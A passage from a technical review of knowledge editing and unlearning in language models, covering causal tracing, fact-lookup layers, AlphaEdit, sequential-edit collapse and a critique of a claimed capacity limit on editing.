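The first figure probably overstates how much the choice of layer matters. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. An edit at the last layer should fail, because ROME inserts its value at the subject's name and no later attention head can carry it to the end of the prompt. One very low score among nine layers is enough to make the layer a strong predictor of the score. Scores at the other layers were so high that they left little variation for tracing to explain.

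On other measures, the layer explained less of the variation, but the tracing effect still added little. For paraphrased prompts, the layer explained 27.9%, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 30.3%. Hase and colleagues got similar results with GPT-2 XL, with questions from zsRE, and with a different localisation method that sets activations to zero. Even for 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, tracing explained only another 0.2% of the variation in rewrite scores.

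Perhaps inserting a false fact is the wrong task for a map of true ones. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other tasks, which for the Eiffel Tower would be:

- making the model give the answer it gave when noise hid the tower's name
- making "Paris" less likely
- making "Paris" more likely
- making the model answer "Paris" even though noise hides the tower's name

The experiments used ROME, MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning on each task. Causal tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation in editing success, and that was in the last task, which most resembles tracing and has little practical use. For making the true answer less likely, it explained at most another 0.3%. This task is the closest to unlearning, but it measures only what the model outputs, so tracing might still help with removing a fact so thoroughly that nobody can recover it.

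Causal tracing still has some use despite these experiments, since it had correctly identified the last token of the subject's name as a good position to edit. But it doesn't predict which layer is best to edit for a particular fact.

### How an edit can work at the wrong layer

An edit to a layer that contributed nothing to the old answer can still outweigh that answer, as in the toy example with Lyon. It can also change what later layers receive. Suppose layers 16 to 20 supply "Paris" and an editor changes only layer 6. If the running vector at "Tower" now resembles that of a Roman landmark, layers 16 to 20 may themselves add points to "Rome". An edit at layer 25 comes too late to change what those layers receive, but it can still outweigh "Paris" if a later attention head copies its signal to the end of the prompt.

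ROME's search for a value can also compensate for an unusual choice of layer, because it tests each trial vector by the output that the later layers compute from it.

Hase and colleagues likewise suggest that an edit overrides information from other layers. They sum up their hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They also find this puzzling, because swapping a transformer's layers badly damages it, so the depth at which information enters should matter. Holmov and colleagues later measured an unusually strong signal after edits to GPT-2 XL. This may partly explain the puzzle, since a strong enough signal could still have an effect even if it entered at the wrong depth.

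### Looking a fact up and passing it on

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2025), the main reply to Hase and colleagues, agrees with them about causal tracing. It found that changes confined to the parts that causal tracing identifies often did no better than training the whole model. Guo, Syed and colleagues argue that causal tracing and other methods that measure effects on the output, which they call output tracing, tend to find the parts that extract an answer and put it into the required form. Blocking those parts can leave the fact available through other routes to the output.

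They looked instead for what they call the fact lookup mechanism, the MLP layers that first add the fact to the running vector. This addition is the early step in the account of recall by Geva, Bastings and colleagues.

Guo and colleagues' first dataset links 1,567 athletes to basketball, baseball or football. Probes trained to read an athlete's sport became much more accurate between layers 2 and 7 of Gemma-7B, and between layers 2 and 8 of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. The researchers treated the MLP layers in these ranges as the lookup mechanism.

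CounterFact has too many possible answers for such probes, so there they used path patching, which alters what one component passes to another while leaving other paths unchanged. They first found the components that directly affect the answer's score, and then the MLP layers that affect it through those components.

To edit a model, the researchers trained only the selected parts and froze the rest. The training rewarded the new answers, the old answers to other questions and good predictions on ordinary text. The comparison groups included parts chosen by causal tracing, parts chosen by attribution patching (a faster approximation), random parts, all MLP layers and the whole model. The traced, random and lookup selections had the same number of trainable weights.

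Guo and colleagues edited models to assign a wrong sport to 16 or 64 athletes, to move all the players of one sport to golf, and to change 16 or 64 CounterFact facts. All the choices of where to edit did about equally well on the prompts used for training, but they differed on multiple-choice questions. When individual athletes had received new sports, models edited in the lookup layers chose the new sport more than 40 percentage points more often than models edited elsewhere.

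They also tried to make models forget which athletes play basketball:

| Parts trained | Still answers "basketball", original prompt | Still answers "basketball", multiple choice | Right answers for other athletes | General exam questions (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 100.0% | 60.2% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 99.8% | 61.1% |
| Fact lookup | 0.2% | 11.0% | 99.5% | 61.3% |
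| Random | 95.2% | 82.2% | 98.0% | 61.2% |
| All MLP layers | 0.0% | 27.9% | 99.4% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 98.5% | 59.5% |

The change guided by attribution patching is a particularly clear example of hiding a fact, because the model never answered "basketball" to the original prompt but picked it in three quarters of the multiple-choice questions. Changing the lookup layers worked far better than changing either traced selection, but only about nine points better than changing the whole model.

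That lead is also hard to interpret. Guessing among four sports would give about 25%, so a score of 11% suggests that the model had learned to avoid "basketball". Basketball is the right answer for every athlete in the forget set, so a model could pass simply by never giving that answer. Assigning different new sports to different athletes is a better test, because no single answer is then wrong for all of them.

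The relearning results give only limited support for editing the lookup layers. Guo and colleagues took models edited to change athletes' sports, retrained them on the true sports of half those athletes and tested them on the other half. As much as 63% of the old information came back after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after lookup edits. But they described edits to the whole model, all MLP layers, random MLP layers or random parts as "competitive" with lookup edits. For CounterFact, no edited model regained more than 7% accuracy, so that test could hardly distinguish the methods.

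Probe results were similarly mixed. In models edited using causal tracing, a probe could read the old sport almost perfectly from early layers. Lookup edits left the least information about the old sport, except in Gemma-2-9B, where editing the whole model or random MLP layers did about as well.

Uneven tuning may also have favoured the lookup layers. Guo and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for causal tracing, fact lookup and the whole model, then reused these settings for the other groups. The random MLP layers, for instance, used the fact lookup settings. Since the best learning rate depended heavily on which parts they trained, some baselines might have done better with their own settings.

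The evidence that output tracing selects poor targets is therefore strong, but the evidence that targeting the lookup layers works better than a broad, untargeted change comes mainly from multiple-choice questions. Guo and colleagues found further support for the lookup layers when they set the same number of weights to zero in each selection instead of retraining them. Changes to the lookup layers again carried over better to multiple-choice questions, but tests with paraphrases and neighbouring subjects showed no significant difference.

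### Finding a stage and finding a fact

The results of Hase and colleagues and of Guo and colleagues are compatible. Hase and colleagues tested whether locating each fact separately predicts where to edit it. Guo and colleagues chose one set of layers for a whole group of facts and tested whether the changes hold up when the question takes another form. Knowing at which stage a model looks facts up may well help, even if tracing each fact separately adds nothing.

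The lookup layers are also a broad location, containing 1.13 billion weights for one set of 16 CounterFact facts. Guo and colleagues could call an edit localised because it changed only those layers, but they had not found a small group of weights that held the 16 facts.

It may be possible to locate knowledge more finely, at the level of neurons. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that respond selectively to one entity, such as a particular person. For 200 entities, these neurons were concentrated in early layers, and suppressing them made the model lose information about the entity. This fits with an early lookup stage and would give an editor a much smaller target, though disabling a neuron is easier than using it to replace one fact about a person and keep the rest.

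### Knowledge in the starting vectors

An editor who searches only the MLP layers may miss knowledge in the embeddings, as Suslik and colleagues suspect. Their method, EMBER, uses 300 sentences about a concept, such as Harry Potter, and 300 neutral ones. It describes the starting vector $e_t$ of each token $t$ in these sentences as a sum of shared directions $z_i$ plus an error:

$$e_t = \sum_i Y_{i,t}\, z_i + \varepsilon_t$$

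Each direction may contribute to only 1% of the tokens, which encourages it to stand for something specific. EMBER then selects a set $F$ of directions that are much stronger in the concept's tokens than in neutral ones, and a language model checks the selection. Finally, EMBER subtracts these directions from the concept's tokens:

$$e_t \leftarrow e_t - \delta \sum_{i \in F} Y_{i,t}\, z_i$$

where $\delta$ sets the strength. If the concept were Paris, the vector for "Louvre" might lose a direction that it shares with "Seine" and "Eiffel" but keep one that it shares with other museums.

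Suslik and colleagues tested this on 18 concepts in Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They combined EMBER with a similar edit to the MLP layers and then retrained the models on a few paragraphs about the erased concept. Llama's accuracy on four-option questions about the concept recovered to 35%, compared with 70–76% with earlier methods.

As a control, they changed the same tokens in two cruder ways, by adding noise and by replacing each vector with an average. With no edits to the MLP layers, Llama answered 76.9% of the concept questions correctly after the noise and 69.6% after the averaging, compared with 45.8% after EMBER. So the effect doesn't come merely from disturbing the right tokens.

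The comparison also raises doubt about whether EMBER lowers accuracy by erasing knowledge. An average vector presumably contains very little about Harry Potter, so swapping it in should remove at least as much knowledge as subtracting a few directions. Yet EMBER lowered accuracy much further. A possible reason is that Suslik and colleagues often got better results with $\delta$ above 1, which subtracts more than the concept's estimated contribution. This could push the vector for "Hogwarts" away from the concept, which would interfere with knowledge stored in later layers without erasing it.

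Such a push might also explain some of the resistance to relearning, if a distorted vector makes it harder for the model to learn anything new about a word. One way to check would be to teach the model invented facts about Hogwarts.

### Memorised text that MLP edits seemed unable to reach

An editor might also have to look in attention heads. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Hakimi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method to stop a model from reproducing a known passage. The method finds MLP neurons that promote a word in the passage and changes what they write into the residual stream.

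The June version reports results for 6,831 passages in OLMo-7B, an open model with public training data. Edits to MLP layers alone failed on about 14% of them. Disabling the attention heads that contributed most stopped 60–64% of these failures, and worked better when the passage copied words from the prompt. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) also reports that removing redundant attention heads suppresses verbatim memorisation. The 14% of failures looked like a clear case of a change failing because it targeted the wrong kind of component.

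The 14% figure now looks doubtful. For a revised version, Hakimi and colleagues checked whether the model would generate each passage on its own, and it closely reproduced only 634 of the 6,831. The others had appeared memorised because the first screening used teacher forcing. The revised abstract and conclusions no longer mention the figure.

They then tried to recover each of the 634 passages by generating 21 outputs in several ways. For all but 19, at least one of four versions of MLP editing prevented recovery, and a stronger setting prevented it for 17 of the 19. An editor wouldn't know in advance which version to use, and the stronger setting did more damage to other text. But these results don't suggest that MLP edits can't prevent recovery of a seventh of memorised passages.

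Edits to the right neurons were much more effective than edits to random ones. The word at which the editor intervened also mattered. With at most five changes per passage, editing at the first suitable word left 64% of the passages recoverable. Editing where the method predicted the most suppression relative to the size of the change left 50%. Repeating this choice after each step, until five changes had been made, left 24%.

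This prediction is about how effective an edit would be, not where the passage is stored. Success depended partly on how much of a requested change the formula can achieve for a given word, a number that has nothing to do with the passage. In the simplest version of the method, all 28 passages where this number was below 5% remained recoverable, compared with 43% of the 256 passages where it was at least 20%.

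The edits were also mostly in late layers, with 84–91% of the changes in the last eight layers of OLMo-7B, depending on the version. By contrast, *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) finds that models in the Pythia family learn memorised text largely in their lower layers, especially the MLP layers. The models differ, so the comparison only suggests that an effective place to intervene need not be where the network stored the material, but Hase and colleagues found something similar for facts.

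The new method also doesn't have an advantage on every model. It left fewer passages recoverable on OLMo-7B than REVS, an older method that makes about 75 times as many changes, but REVS left fewer on the other three models. Hakimi and colleagues say they reduced reproduction under the conditions they tested. They don't claim to have removed the underlying information.

### Maps that go out of date

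Even an accurate map describes a network at one moment, and unlearning and fine-tuning go on changing the weights. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tracked how the parts responsible for a task shift while a model trains. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B and repeatedly searched for each task's circuit, meaning the connections between components that matter most for the answer. If $I_e$ is the effect of connection $e$ on the output, the distance between two maps is

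$$\text{distance} = \sum_e \left| I_e^{\text{after}} - I_e^{\text{before}} \right|$$

Suppose one connection's effect falls from 0.6 to 0.2 during training while another's rises from 0.1 to 0.5. These changes add up to a distance of 0.8. Using the old map to train only the components around the first connection would have frozen those around the second, which the model would otherwise have come to rely on.

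Circuits moved considerably in these experiments, even for a task that a model had already performed with over 85% accuracy. Some of the measured movement may be noise, because different samples of the same task can produce different maps. Chen and colleagues also measured how well the maps from different samples agreed, and interpret poor agreement as a sign that the model hasn't yet settled on a way of doing the task.

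Attention components shifted much more than MLP components. Chen and colleagues therefore suspect that localisation appears to work well because researchers often test it on factual knowledge, which depends mostly on MLP layers. For someone who wants to change a fact, a map of where it is stored seems likely to stay useful for longer than a map of a skill that depends on attention.

A map of where a network stores knowledge can become outdated during a long series of edits or a long unlearning run, though a single ROME edit leaves little time for this. One remedy is to repeat the search along the way, as Hakimi and colleagues do by choosing new positions and neurons on the partly edited model. The repeated searches mean that each change takes more computation.

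### Controls for a convincing test

A method that claims to benefit from location has to beat several simpler ways of choosing what to change. Each comparison rules out a different explanation:

| The located part does better than | What this rules out |
|---|---|
| A random part of the same size | Any change of that size would have worked |
| A random part of the same size, in the same layers | Knowing the right layers was enough |
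| The part located for a different fact | The method found parts that help with facts in general |
| The whole model, tuned just as carefully | A broad change would have done as well |

Random parts of the model are the weakest baseline. In the basketball experiment, changing them did almost nothing, while changing the whole model worked nearly as well as changing the lookup layers. A more demanding comparison would be with neighbouring early MLP layers chosen without probes. If changing those worked as well, a rule of thumb would be enough to choose the layers.

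For anyone who wants to change facts individually, the most important control is to make the same change to the part located for a different fact. Bandarkar and colleagues used this control when they disabled experts, but disabling a part is a different task from rewriting its contents.

A stronger edit usually alters the chosen fact more reliably but harms other abilities more, so researchers should compare methods at the same level of damage. They should also collect both free-form and multiple-choice answers.

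In the Eiffel Tower example, an editor would run the test by changing "Paris" to "Rome" in two fresh copies of the model. One edit would use the weights located for the Eiffel Tower, and the other would use an equal number of weights located for a different landmark, such as Angkor Wat. If the two edits held up equally well under reworded questions and retraining, locating the tower's own weights would not have improved the edit.

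## What else changes when facts are edited

An edit can make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome however the question is worded, and still damage other things the model has stored. Selectivity requires the edit to change the facts that follow from the new one, such as the tower's country, and leave everything else, such as the Louvre's location, as it was.

Updating the consequences of an edited fact without disturbing unrelated facts is difficult because a weight edit spreads by similarity rather than by logic. A ROME edit changes the layer's output for another subject in proportion to the overlap between the two subjects' keys. Suppose an edit moves the Eiffel Tower out of Paris. The Louvre's key probably overlaps with the tower's, since both are famous buildings in Paris, but the Louvre's location should not change. The answer to a question about the tallest structure in Paris should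 change, but that question may never produce the tower's key at the edited layer. Letting the edit spread further to update more consequences may well change the Louvre's location first, and confining it tightly to protect the Louvre leaves more consequences out of date.

It can also be unclear which other facts an edit implies. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) give the example of an edit that makes Reggie Miller, not Michael Jordan, the NBA's most valuable player of 1998. Should the model now conclude that Jordan's team, the Chicago Bulls, missed that year's finals, or that Miller played for the Bulls? CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts avoid such questions by testing only facts that clearly should stay the same.

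Researchers use "locality" to mean different things. Benz and colleagues mean that an edit changes few weights, while Liu and colleagues mean that the model keeps its answers to unrelated prompts. An edit can have either property without the other.

### How overlapping keys cause side effects

Suppose all keys have length one and typical keys point in all directions equally often. An edit that changes the tower's value by a gap $g$ then changes the output for another key $k$ by

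$$(k_* \cdot k)\, g$$

where $k_*$ is the tower's key. Two random directions in $d$ dimensions have an average overlap of zero and a typical overlap of $1/\sqrt{d}$, positive or negative. With 16,384 dimensions, that is 1/128. One edit therefore disturbs a bystander by about 0.8% of the change it makes to its own target. (The keys in Llama-3-8B have 14,336 dimensions, which gives 1/120.)

Such small disturbances add up over many edits. If their signs are random, they partly cancel, and the total grows with the square root of the number of edits. After 10,000 equal edits, the typical disturbance to a bystander is

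$$\frac{\sqrt{10{,}000}}{128} = \frac{100}{128} \approx 0.78$$

of one edit. If all the disturbances pushed the same way, the total would be about 78 edits.

Real keys can fare worse than in this illustration because they aren't random. Activation patterns share components found in nearly all text, so their overlaps may tend to be positive and cancel less. The matrix $C$ in ROME reduces this problem by steering changes away from common directions, but it can't remove the overlap between related subjects. If the Louvre's key has an overlap of 0.3 with the tower's, a single edit to a fact about the tower already disturbs the output for the Louvre by 30%. Two edits to different facts about the tower have almost the same key, so the later one can largely replace the earlier one. Liu and colleagues criticise an older stability analysis for assuming that edited keys are at right angles to one another,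 which they say is rarely true in practice.

How much a disturbance to other facts matters depends on the strength of the edit. Holmov and colleagues measured a strength of about 35 times the layer's original contribution in GPT-2 XL. At that strength, if just 3% of an edit affected an unrelated fact, it could add a change as large as that contribution.

### Editing in directions that protected facts don't use

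*AlphaEdit* (2024) proposes confining each edit to directions that protected keys do not use. The editor first collects a sample of keys to protect, the columns of a matrix $K_0$, and computes a projection matrix $P$. Multiplying a vector by $P$ removes the part of it that lies in the directions used by the protected keys, so $PK_0 = 0$. The editor then allows only changes of the form $\tilde{\Delta}P$, which gives

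$$(W + \tilde{\Delta}P)K_0 = WK_0 + \tilde{\Delta}(PK_0) = WK_0$$

The layer's outputs for the protected keys stay the same, however large the change is. As Suresh and Hariharan set out, the method chooses among the allowed changes by minimising

$$\lVert (W + \tilde{\Delta}P)K_1 - V_1 \rVert^2 + \lVert \tilde{\Delta}PK_p \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert \tilde{\Delta}P \rVert^2$$

Here $K_1$ and $V_1$ hold the keys and values of the new facts, and $K_p$ holds the keys of facts from earlier edits. The second term penalises disturbing earlier edits but doesn't rule it out, and the third keeps the change small.

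In the two-dimensional example, the tower's key is $k_* = (1, 0)$. Suppose the editor wants to protect a landmark whose key is (0.6, 0.8). Every row of the change must then be at right angles to (0.6, 0.8), so it has to be a multiple of (0.8, −0.6). The tower's key has an overlap of only 0.8 with this direction. To deliver the whole gap, the editor must scale the direction up by 1/0.8, which gives the row

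$$1.25 \times (0.8, -0.6) = (1, -0.75)$$

An exact solution exists, but it needs a change 1.25 times as large as the unprotected edit, whose row is (1, 0). AlphaEdit would stop slightly short of this solution because it penalizes the size of the change. The protected landmark keeps its old value. But the Colosseum, whose key (0, 1) the editor didn't protect, now returns (0.75, 0.25) instead of (0, 1), so the edit has moved its stored location much of the way to Paris.

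Protecting a key requires a larger change when that key resembles the edited one. With a protected key of (0.96, 0.28), the change would have to be about 3.6 times as large as the unprotected edit. Unfortunately, the facts most like the edited one are also those that most need protection. If the editor also protects a second key that isn't a multiple of the first, only the zero vector is at right angles to both, so the edit can't change anything.

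Real keys have thousands of dimensions, and each independent protected key uses up one. A large, varied sample of keys probably uses every direction at least slightly. AlphaEdit therefore builds $P$ from the directions whose use is "numerically zero", in Suresh and Hariharan's words. The choice of cut-off determines how exact the protection is. The guarantee also covers only the sampled keys, and only at the edited layers.

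Suresh and Hariharan's tests show how much these qualifications matter. They made 2,000 CounterFact edits to each of eight models, in batches of 100:

| Model | New object preferred, edited prompts | Neighbours right before editing | Neighbours right after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 99.3% | 89.5% | 69.0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5% | 78.1% | 66.1% |
| GPT-J | 99.8% | 83.4% | 75.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 91.7% | 85.1% | 60.0% |
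| Llama-3.2-3B | 97.5% | 87.1% | 66.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 99.8% | 84.0% | 80.0% |
| Phi-3-3.8B | 48.9% | 54.5% | 49.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 45.3% | 86.1% | 55.2% |

Qwen2.5-3B lost only four points on neighbouring facts, but the Llama models lost between 20 and 25. On zsRE, whose unrelated facts are much less similar to the edited ones, Llama-3-8B's score for side effects barely changed. The protection therefore seems weakest for facts close to the edited ones, as expected from the example with overlapping keys.

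The failures on Phi-3 and Gemma-2 may have different causes. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that Phi-3's merged weight matrices cause the method to look for the subject's key in the wrong place. But the unedited Phi-3 scored close to chance and hardly distinguished "Paris" from "Berlin", so the test may have failed. Gemma-2 rescales each MLP layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, while AlphaEdit assumes that the output is added directly. This mismatch could plausibly explain the failure, though Friedman and Song used a different procedure to make Gemma-2-2B place the tower in Rome.

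### Single edits that wreck a model

A single edit can seriously damage a model. Benz and colleagues used ROME to make GPT-2 XL complete "China is located on the continent of" with "Antarctica". Afterward, the model's perplexity on ordinary text was 50 times as high as before.

Yang and colleagues had already linked such collapses to single-token subjects at the very start of the prompt. Benz and colleagues checked this with two further edits. One placed Sri Lanka, which is more than one token, at the start of the prompt, and the other placed Germany, a single token, in the middle. Neither edit noticeably damaged the model.

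The cause is the denominator in ROME's formula, which sets the scale of the weight change. If the denominator is a thousand times smaller than usual and nothing else shrinks with it, the weight change is a thousand times larger, and the outputs for other keys that overlap with the edited one change far more than they should. In the China edit, both the denominator and the size of the weight change were about three orders of magnitude outside their normal ranges. An editor could catch this by checking either number before saving the new weights.

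Such a check would miss damage that builds up slowly. It would also miss a model that still has reasonable perplexity but has started to answer related questions wrongly.

### Why sequences of edits cause collapse

Whether edits are made together or one after another matters a great deal. In a November 2026 analysis, Liu and colleagues compare three methods for sequential editing that differ in how each update treats the previous ones.

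A history-agnostic editor ignores them and protects only the original knowledge. A history-regularised editor adds the keys of earlier edits to the knowledge it protects. AlphaEdit does this through the term with $K_p$. Liu and colleagues' own batch-equivalent editor goes further and produces the same weights as if all the edits so far had arrived at once. If $D_t$ is the total change after $t$ edits, edit number $t$ adds

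$$D_t - D_{t-1} = (g_t - D_{t-1}k_t)\,(M_t^{-1}k_t)^{T}$$

where $g_t$ is the gap between the requested value and what the original weights return for the new key, $k_t$. The matrix $M_t$ summarises the protected keys and all edited keys so far, including the new one. The product $D_{t-1}k_t$ is how much earlier edits have already changed the output for the new key. Subtracting it prevents the editor from adding the same correction again.

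A network with one weight and one kind of key shows the difference. Suppose the original knowledge and each edit count equally, and the gap is one unit at every step. The history-agnostic editor adds 1/2 unit each time. The history-regularised editor adds 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4, and so on. The batch-equivalent editor's total change after $t$ edits is $t/(t+1)$, which is always less than one unit.

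| Treatment of earlier edits | Total change after 10,000 edits in the example | Edits that real models withstood |
|---|---|---|
| History-agnostic | 5,000 | A few hundred |
| History-regularised | 8.8 | Thousands |
| Batch-equivalent | 1.0 | 10,000, the most tested |

The example is a worst case, because a gap would normally shrink as the weight approached the requested value. Liu and colleagues prove corresponding upper limits on growth for real weight matrices. The limit is proportional to the number of edits for history-agnostic editing and to the logarithm of that number for history-regularised editing. For batch-equivalent editing, it doesn't depend on the number of edits.

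These limits apply to the size of the weights, so they don't directly show when a model's answers will fail. The proofs also assume that keys and gaps stay below a fixed size. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that both can grow with the weights once a model is near collapse, which is why the measured growth can be much faster than the limits imply. Their analysis explains why some editors approach collapse sooner than others, but it doesn't describe the collapse itself.

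The experiments still broadly support the ranking. Liu and colleagues made 10,000 edits one at a time to several models, and tested whether each editor's new facts held, what side effects it had and how the model's general language ability changed. With history-regularised MEMIT, the weights grew sharply at around 6,000 edits, just as general ability and editing success fell. Some other methods trim or restrict each change after computing it, for example by setting its smallest entries to zero. Liu and colleagues added four such methods to a history-agnostic version of AlphaEdit, but these delayed collapse by at most a few hundred edits.

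Batch-equivalent MEMIT held up much better in Qwen3-8B:

| Measure | After 1,000 edits | After 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| New answer on the edited prompt | 98.8% | 91.3% |
| New answer on paraphrases | 54.4% | 49.0% |
| Expected answer for unrelated facts | 11.3% | 8.8% |
| General exam questions (MMLU) | 72.5% | 70.5% |

The first three rows use CounterFact but count an answer as correct only if it is the model's top prediction, which is much harder than ranking it above one alternative. That partly explains the low scores for unrelated facts, though the comparison starts at 1,000 edits and so doesn't show any damage done before then. The model also used the new fact in only about half of the paraphrases, so keeping it usable through 10,000 edits doesn't mean that 10,000 facts were fully replaced.

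Rounding also affects the results of a long series of edits. One version of the batch-equivalent editor repeatedly updates both the inverse of $M_t$ and the edited weights. Another recomputes the total change from the original weights each time. The two are algebraically identical, but after 10,000 CounterFact edits the first had a success rate of 81.2% and the second 91.3%. The exact equivalence to batch editing also no longer holds when changes to one layer alter the keys of the next, as they do in standard MEMIT.

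### How many edits a model can bear

A count of edits means little unless the batch size is also known. Suresh and Hariharan made 2,000 edits in batches of 100, which required only 20 updates, whereas Liu and colleagues' procedure would have required 2,000. This probably helps explain why AlphaEdit still worked after 2,000 edits in the first study but had failed by about that number in the second.

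When Suresh and Hariharan went on to 10,000 edits, the results became erratic. Chance on this measure is 50%:

| Model | New object preferred after 2,000 edits | After 5,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| GPT-J | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |

GPT-J's recovery is hard to believe. The edits were cumulative, so the model would have had to regain thousands of facts it had apparently lost, without anyone inserting them again. Its performance on general language tests declined only gradually over the same range, which fits poorly with a real collapse at 5,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is real or a measurement error. Until someone repeats the test, the figures support the claim that AlphaEdit usually works for 2,000 to 3,000 edits in batches of 100,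 but they don't establish a precise breaking point.

The damage to Llama-3-8B's other abilities is clearer. Its score on MMLU fell from roughly 0.6 to 0.1 (out of 1) over the 10,000 edits. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, it fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1, with a sharp drop after about 5,000 edits. Performance also dropped at around that point on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses dangerous requests while still answering harmless ones that sound dangerous. Changing only facts about landmarks and people could therefore also make a model's refusals less reliable.

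Even 2,000 edits may do harm that the standard scores don't measure. Suresh and Hariharan found that the text-generation code they had inherited could produce incoherent text. Replacing it improved the unedited models' consistency scores, but the edited models still wrote incoherently. They couldn't tell whether the cause was another bug or the edits themselves. If it was the edits, a model can score 99% on edited prompts and still be of little use.

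### When related concepts lose their arrangement

An edit may disturb separately stored facts through interference between their keys. But a model can also store related facts in the arrangement of their representations. In Llama-3.1-405B, for example, the activations for the days of the week form a ring when projected onto a plane. Tuesday's position on the ring may help the model work out both the next day and the day three days earlier.

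Nishi and colleagues studied what an edit does to such an arrangement. They trained a small two-layer transformer on 2,048 invented entities arranged in three rings, each containing all of them in a different random order. Each ring has eight relations, which link an entity to those one, two, three or four places away in either direction. The training texts were random walks through these facts. For some pairs of opposite relations, the researchers left out direct statements of one direction to test whether the model could infer it from the other.

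After training, the model's activations reflected the rings. Nishi and colleagues used ROME and similar methods to change single facts in one ring, and checked whether this affected the other facts. The edits distorted the arrangement of entities far beyond the edited one and sometimes destroyed the ring, an effect the researchers call representation shattering. The model became worse at recalling facts and inferring new ones. The damage tended to be greater when the new answer was further from the old one around the ring.

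One edit to a ring can affect many other facts because the facts share steps between neighbours. Each step is part of ten clockwise facts: one that spans one place, two that span two, three that span three and four that span four. Including the anticlockwise facts brings the total to 20. An edit that changes one of these facts contradicts the other 19 unless they change too.

It isn't obvious what related facts should change to after an edit. If someone edits a model so that Wednesday comes after Monday, Tuesday has no clear place in the week. Part of the damage from such an edit may come from this incoherence. Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome leaves a coherent world, so that edit might do less harm.

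Nishi and colleagues found similar distortions for the days of the week in pretrained Llama and Mamba models (Mamba is a language model design without attention). They also report preliminary results for countries and their cities, which are closer to the tower example. Representation shattering is therefore a plausible explanation for some side effects of editing, but most of the detailed evidence comes from a tiny network built to have neat rings. Shattering is also a reason why protecting a list of separate keys might not be enough, since a model's inferences can depend on how its representations relate to one another.

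### The claim that perfect editing is impossible

*The Deterministic Horizon*, Dongxin Guo's 2026 doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, claims that beyond a computable capacity, no edit can combine perfect locality with perfect generalisation. The thesis puts this capacity at about 13 edits for Llama-2 7B and recommends retraining after that. (A different Guo co-wrote *Mechanistic Unlearning*.)

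The argument has four premises:

1. A weight matrix acts as a linear memory that returns a value for each of $n$ stored keys.
2. The number of keys is larger than the number of dimensions $d$, so $\alpha = n/d$ is above one. This is the superposition hypothesis.
3. The keys point in nearly random directions, with overlaps no larger than $c/\sqrt{d}$ for some constant $c$.
4. Perfect generalisation means that the layer returns exactly the new value for the edited key. Perfect locality means that its output for every other stored key stays exactly the same.

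The basic impossibility follows easily if the other keys between them cover all $d$ dimensions. The edited key is then a weighted sum of the others, $k_i = \sum_j a_j k_j$. Perfect locality requires $\Delta k_j = 0$ for each of them, so

$$\Delta k_i = \sum_j a_j\, \Delta k_j = 0$$

and the edit can't change its own target either. This is what happened in the two-dimensional example, where a second independent protected key left AlphaEdit no room.

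It is a result about perfection, though. A model can tolerate small changes to a layer's output as long as its answers stay the same. To show that editing fails in practice, Guo needs the figure of 13 edits, which comes from

$$K^* = \frac{\tau\sqrt{d}}{c\,\eta\,(1 - 1/\alpha)}$$

where $\tau$ is the largest tolerable disturbance and $\eta$ the average size of an edit. For Llama-2 7B, Guo uses $\tau = 0.1$, $d = 4{,}096$, $c = 1.10$, $\eta = 0.87$ and $\alpha = 2.1$, which gives 12.8.

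The proof doesn't support this formula. Premise 3 sets an upper limit on the overlaps, but the proof uses the same constant as if it were a lower limit on the damage they cause. The formula also adds up the disturbances from successive edits as if they all pushed the same way. Yet the proof itself assumes that they are independent and adds their variances, which means that they partly cancel. With Guo's own numbers, that calculation gives

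$$K = \frac{\tau^2 d}{c^2\eta^2(1 - 1/\alpha)} \approx 85$$

edits, more than six times as many. To get from the variances to the formula, Guo appeals to Markov's inequality, which puts an upper limit on the chance of a large disturbance. It could help to show that a certain number of edits is safe, but it can't show that a larger number is harmful.

The premise about superposition is also open to challenge. Researchers dispute how common superposition is, and Guo's choice of dimension is questionable. Guo takes $d$ to be 4,096, the width of Llama-2 7B's residual stream, but ROME and MEMIT edit a matrix whose keys are patterns across the neurons of an MLP layer, and in this model those keys have 11,008 dimensions. With $\alpha = 2.1$, the thesis in effect assumes about 8,600 stored keys, which could all be independent in 11,008 dimensions. The impossibility would then disappear. The real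 number of stored items may be much higher, but nobody has a reliable count. This number strongly affects the formula's result, since $K^*$ falls to about 7 if $\alpha$ is very large and grows without limit as $\alpha$ approaches one.

Guo also offers experimental support. Across four models from GPT-2 Small to Llama-2 7B, the predicted capacities of 4.7 to 12.8 edits were all within about half an edit of the observed ones. This is a striking match, but Guo chose $\tau$ to mark the point where forgetting becomes measurable, so the agreement is partly built in. The share of 5,000 general-knowledge facts that Llama-2 7B retained shows no sudden change near 13 edits:

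| Edits | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.1% | 99.4% |
| 5 | 96.2% | 97.8% |
| 10 | 90.8% | 94.7% |
| 15 | 84.1% | 90.4% |
| 25 | 74.3% | 83.7% |
| 50 | 58.1% | 72.9% |

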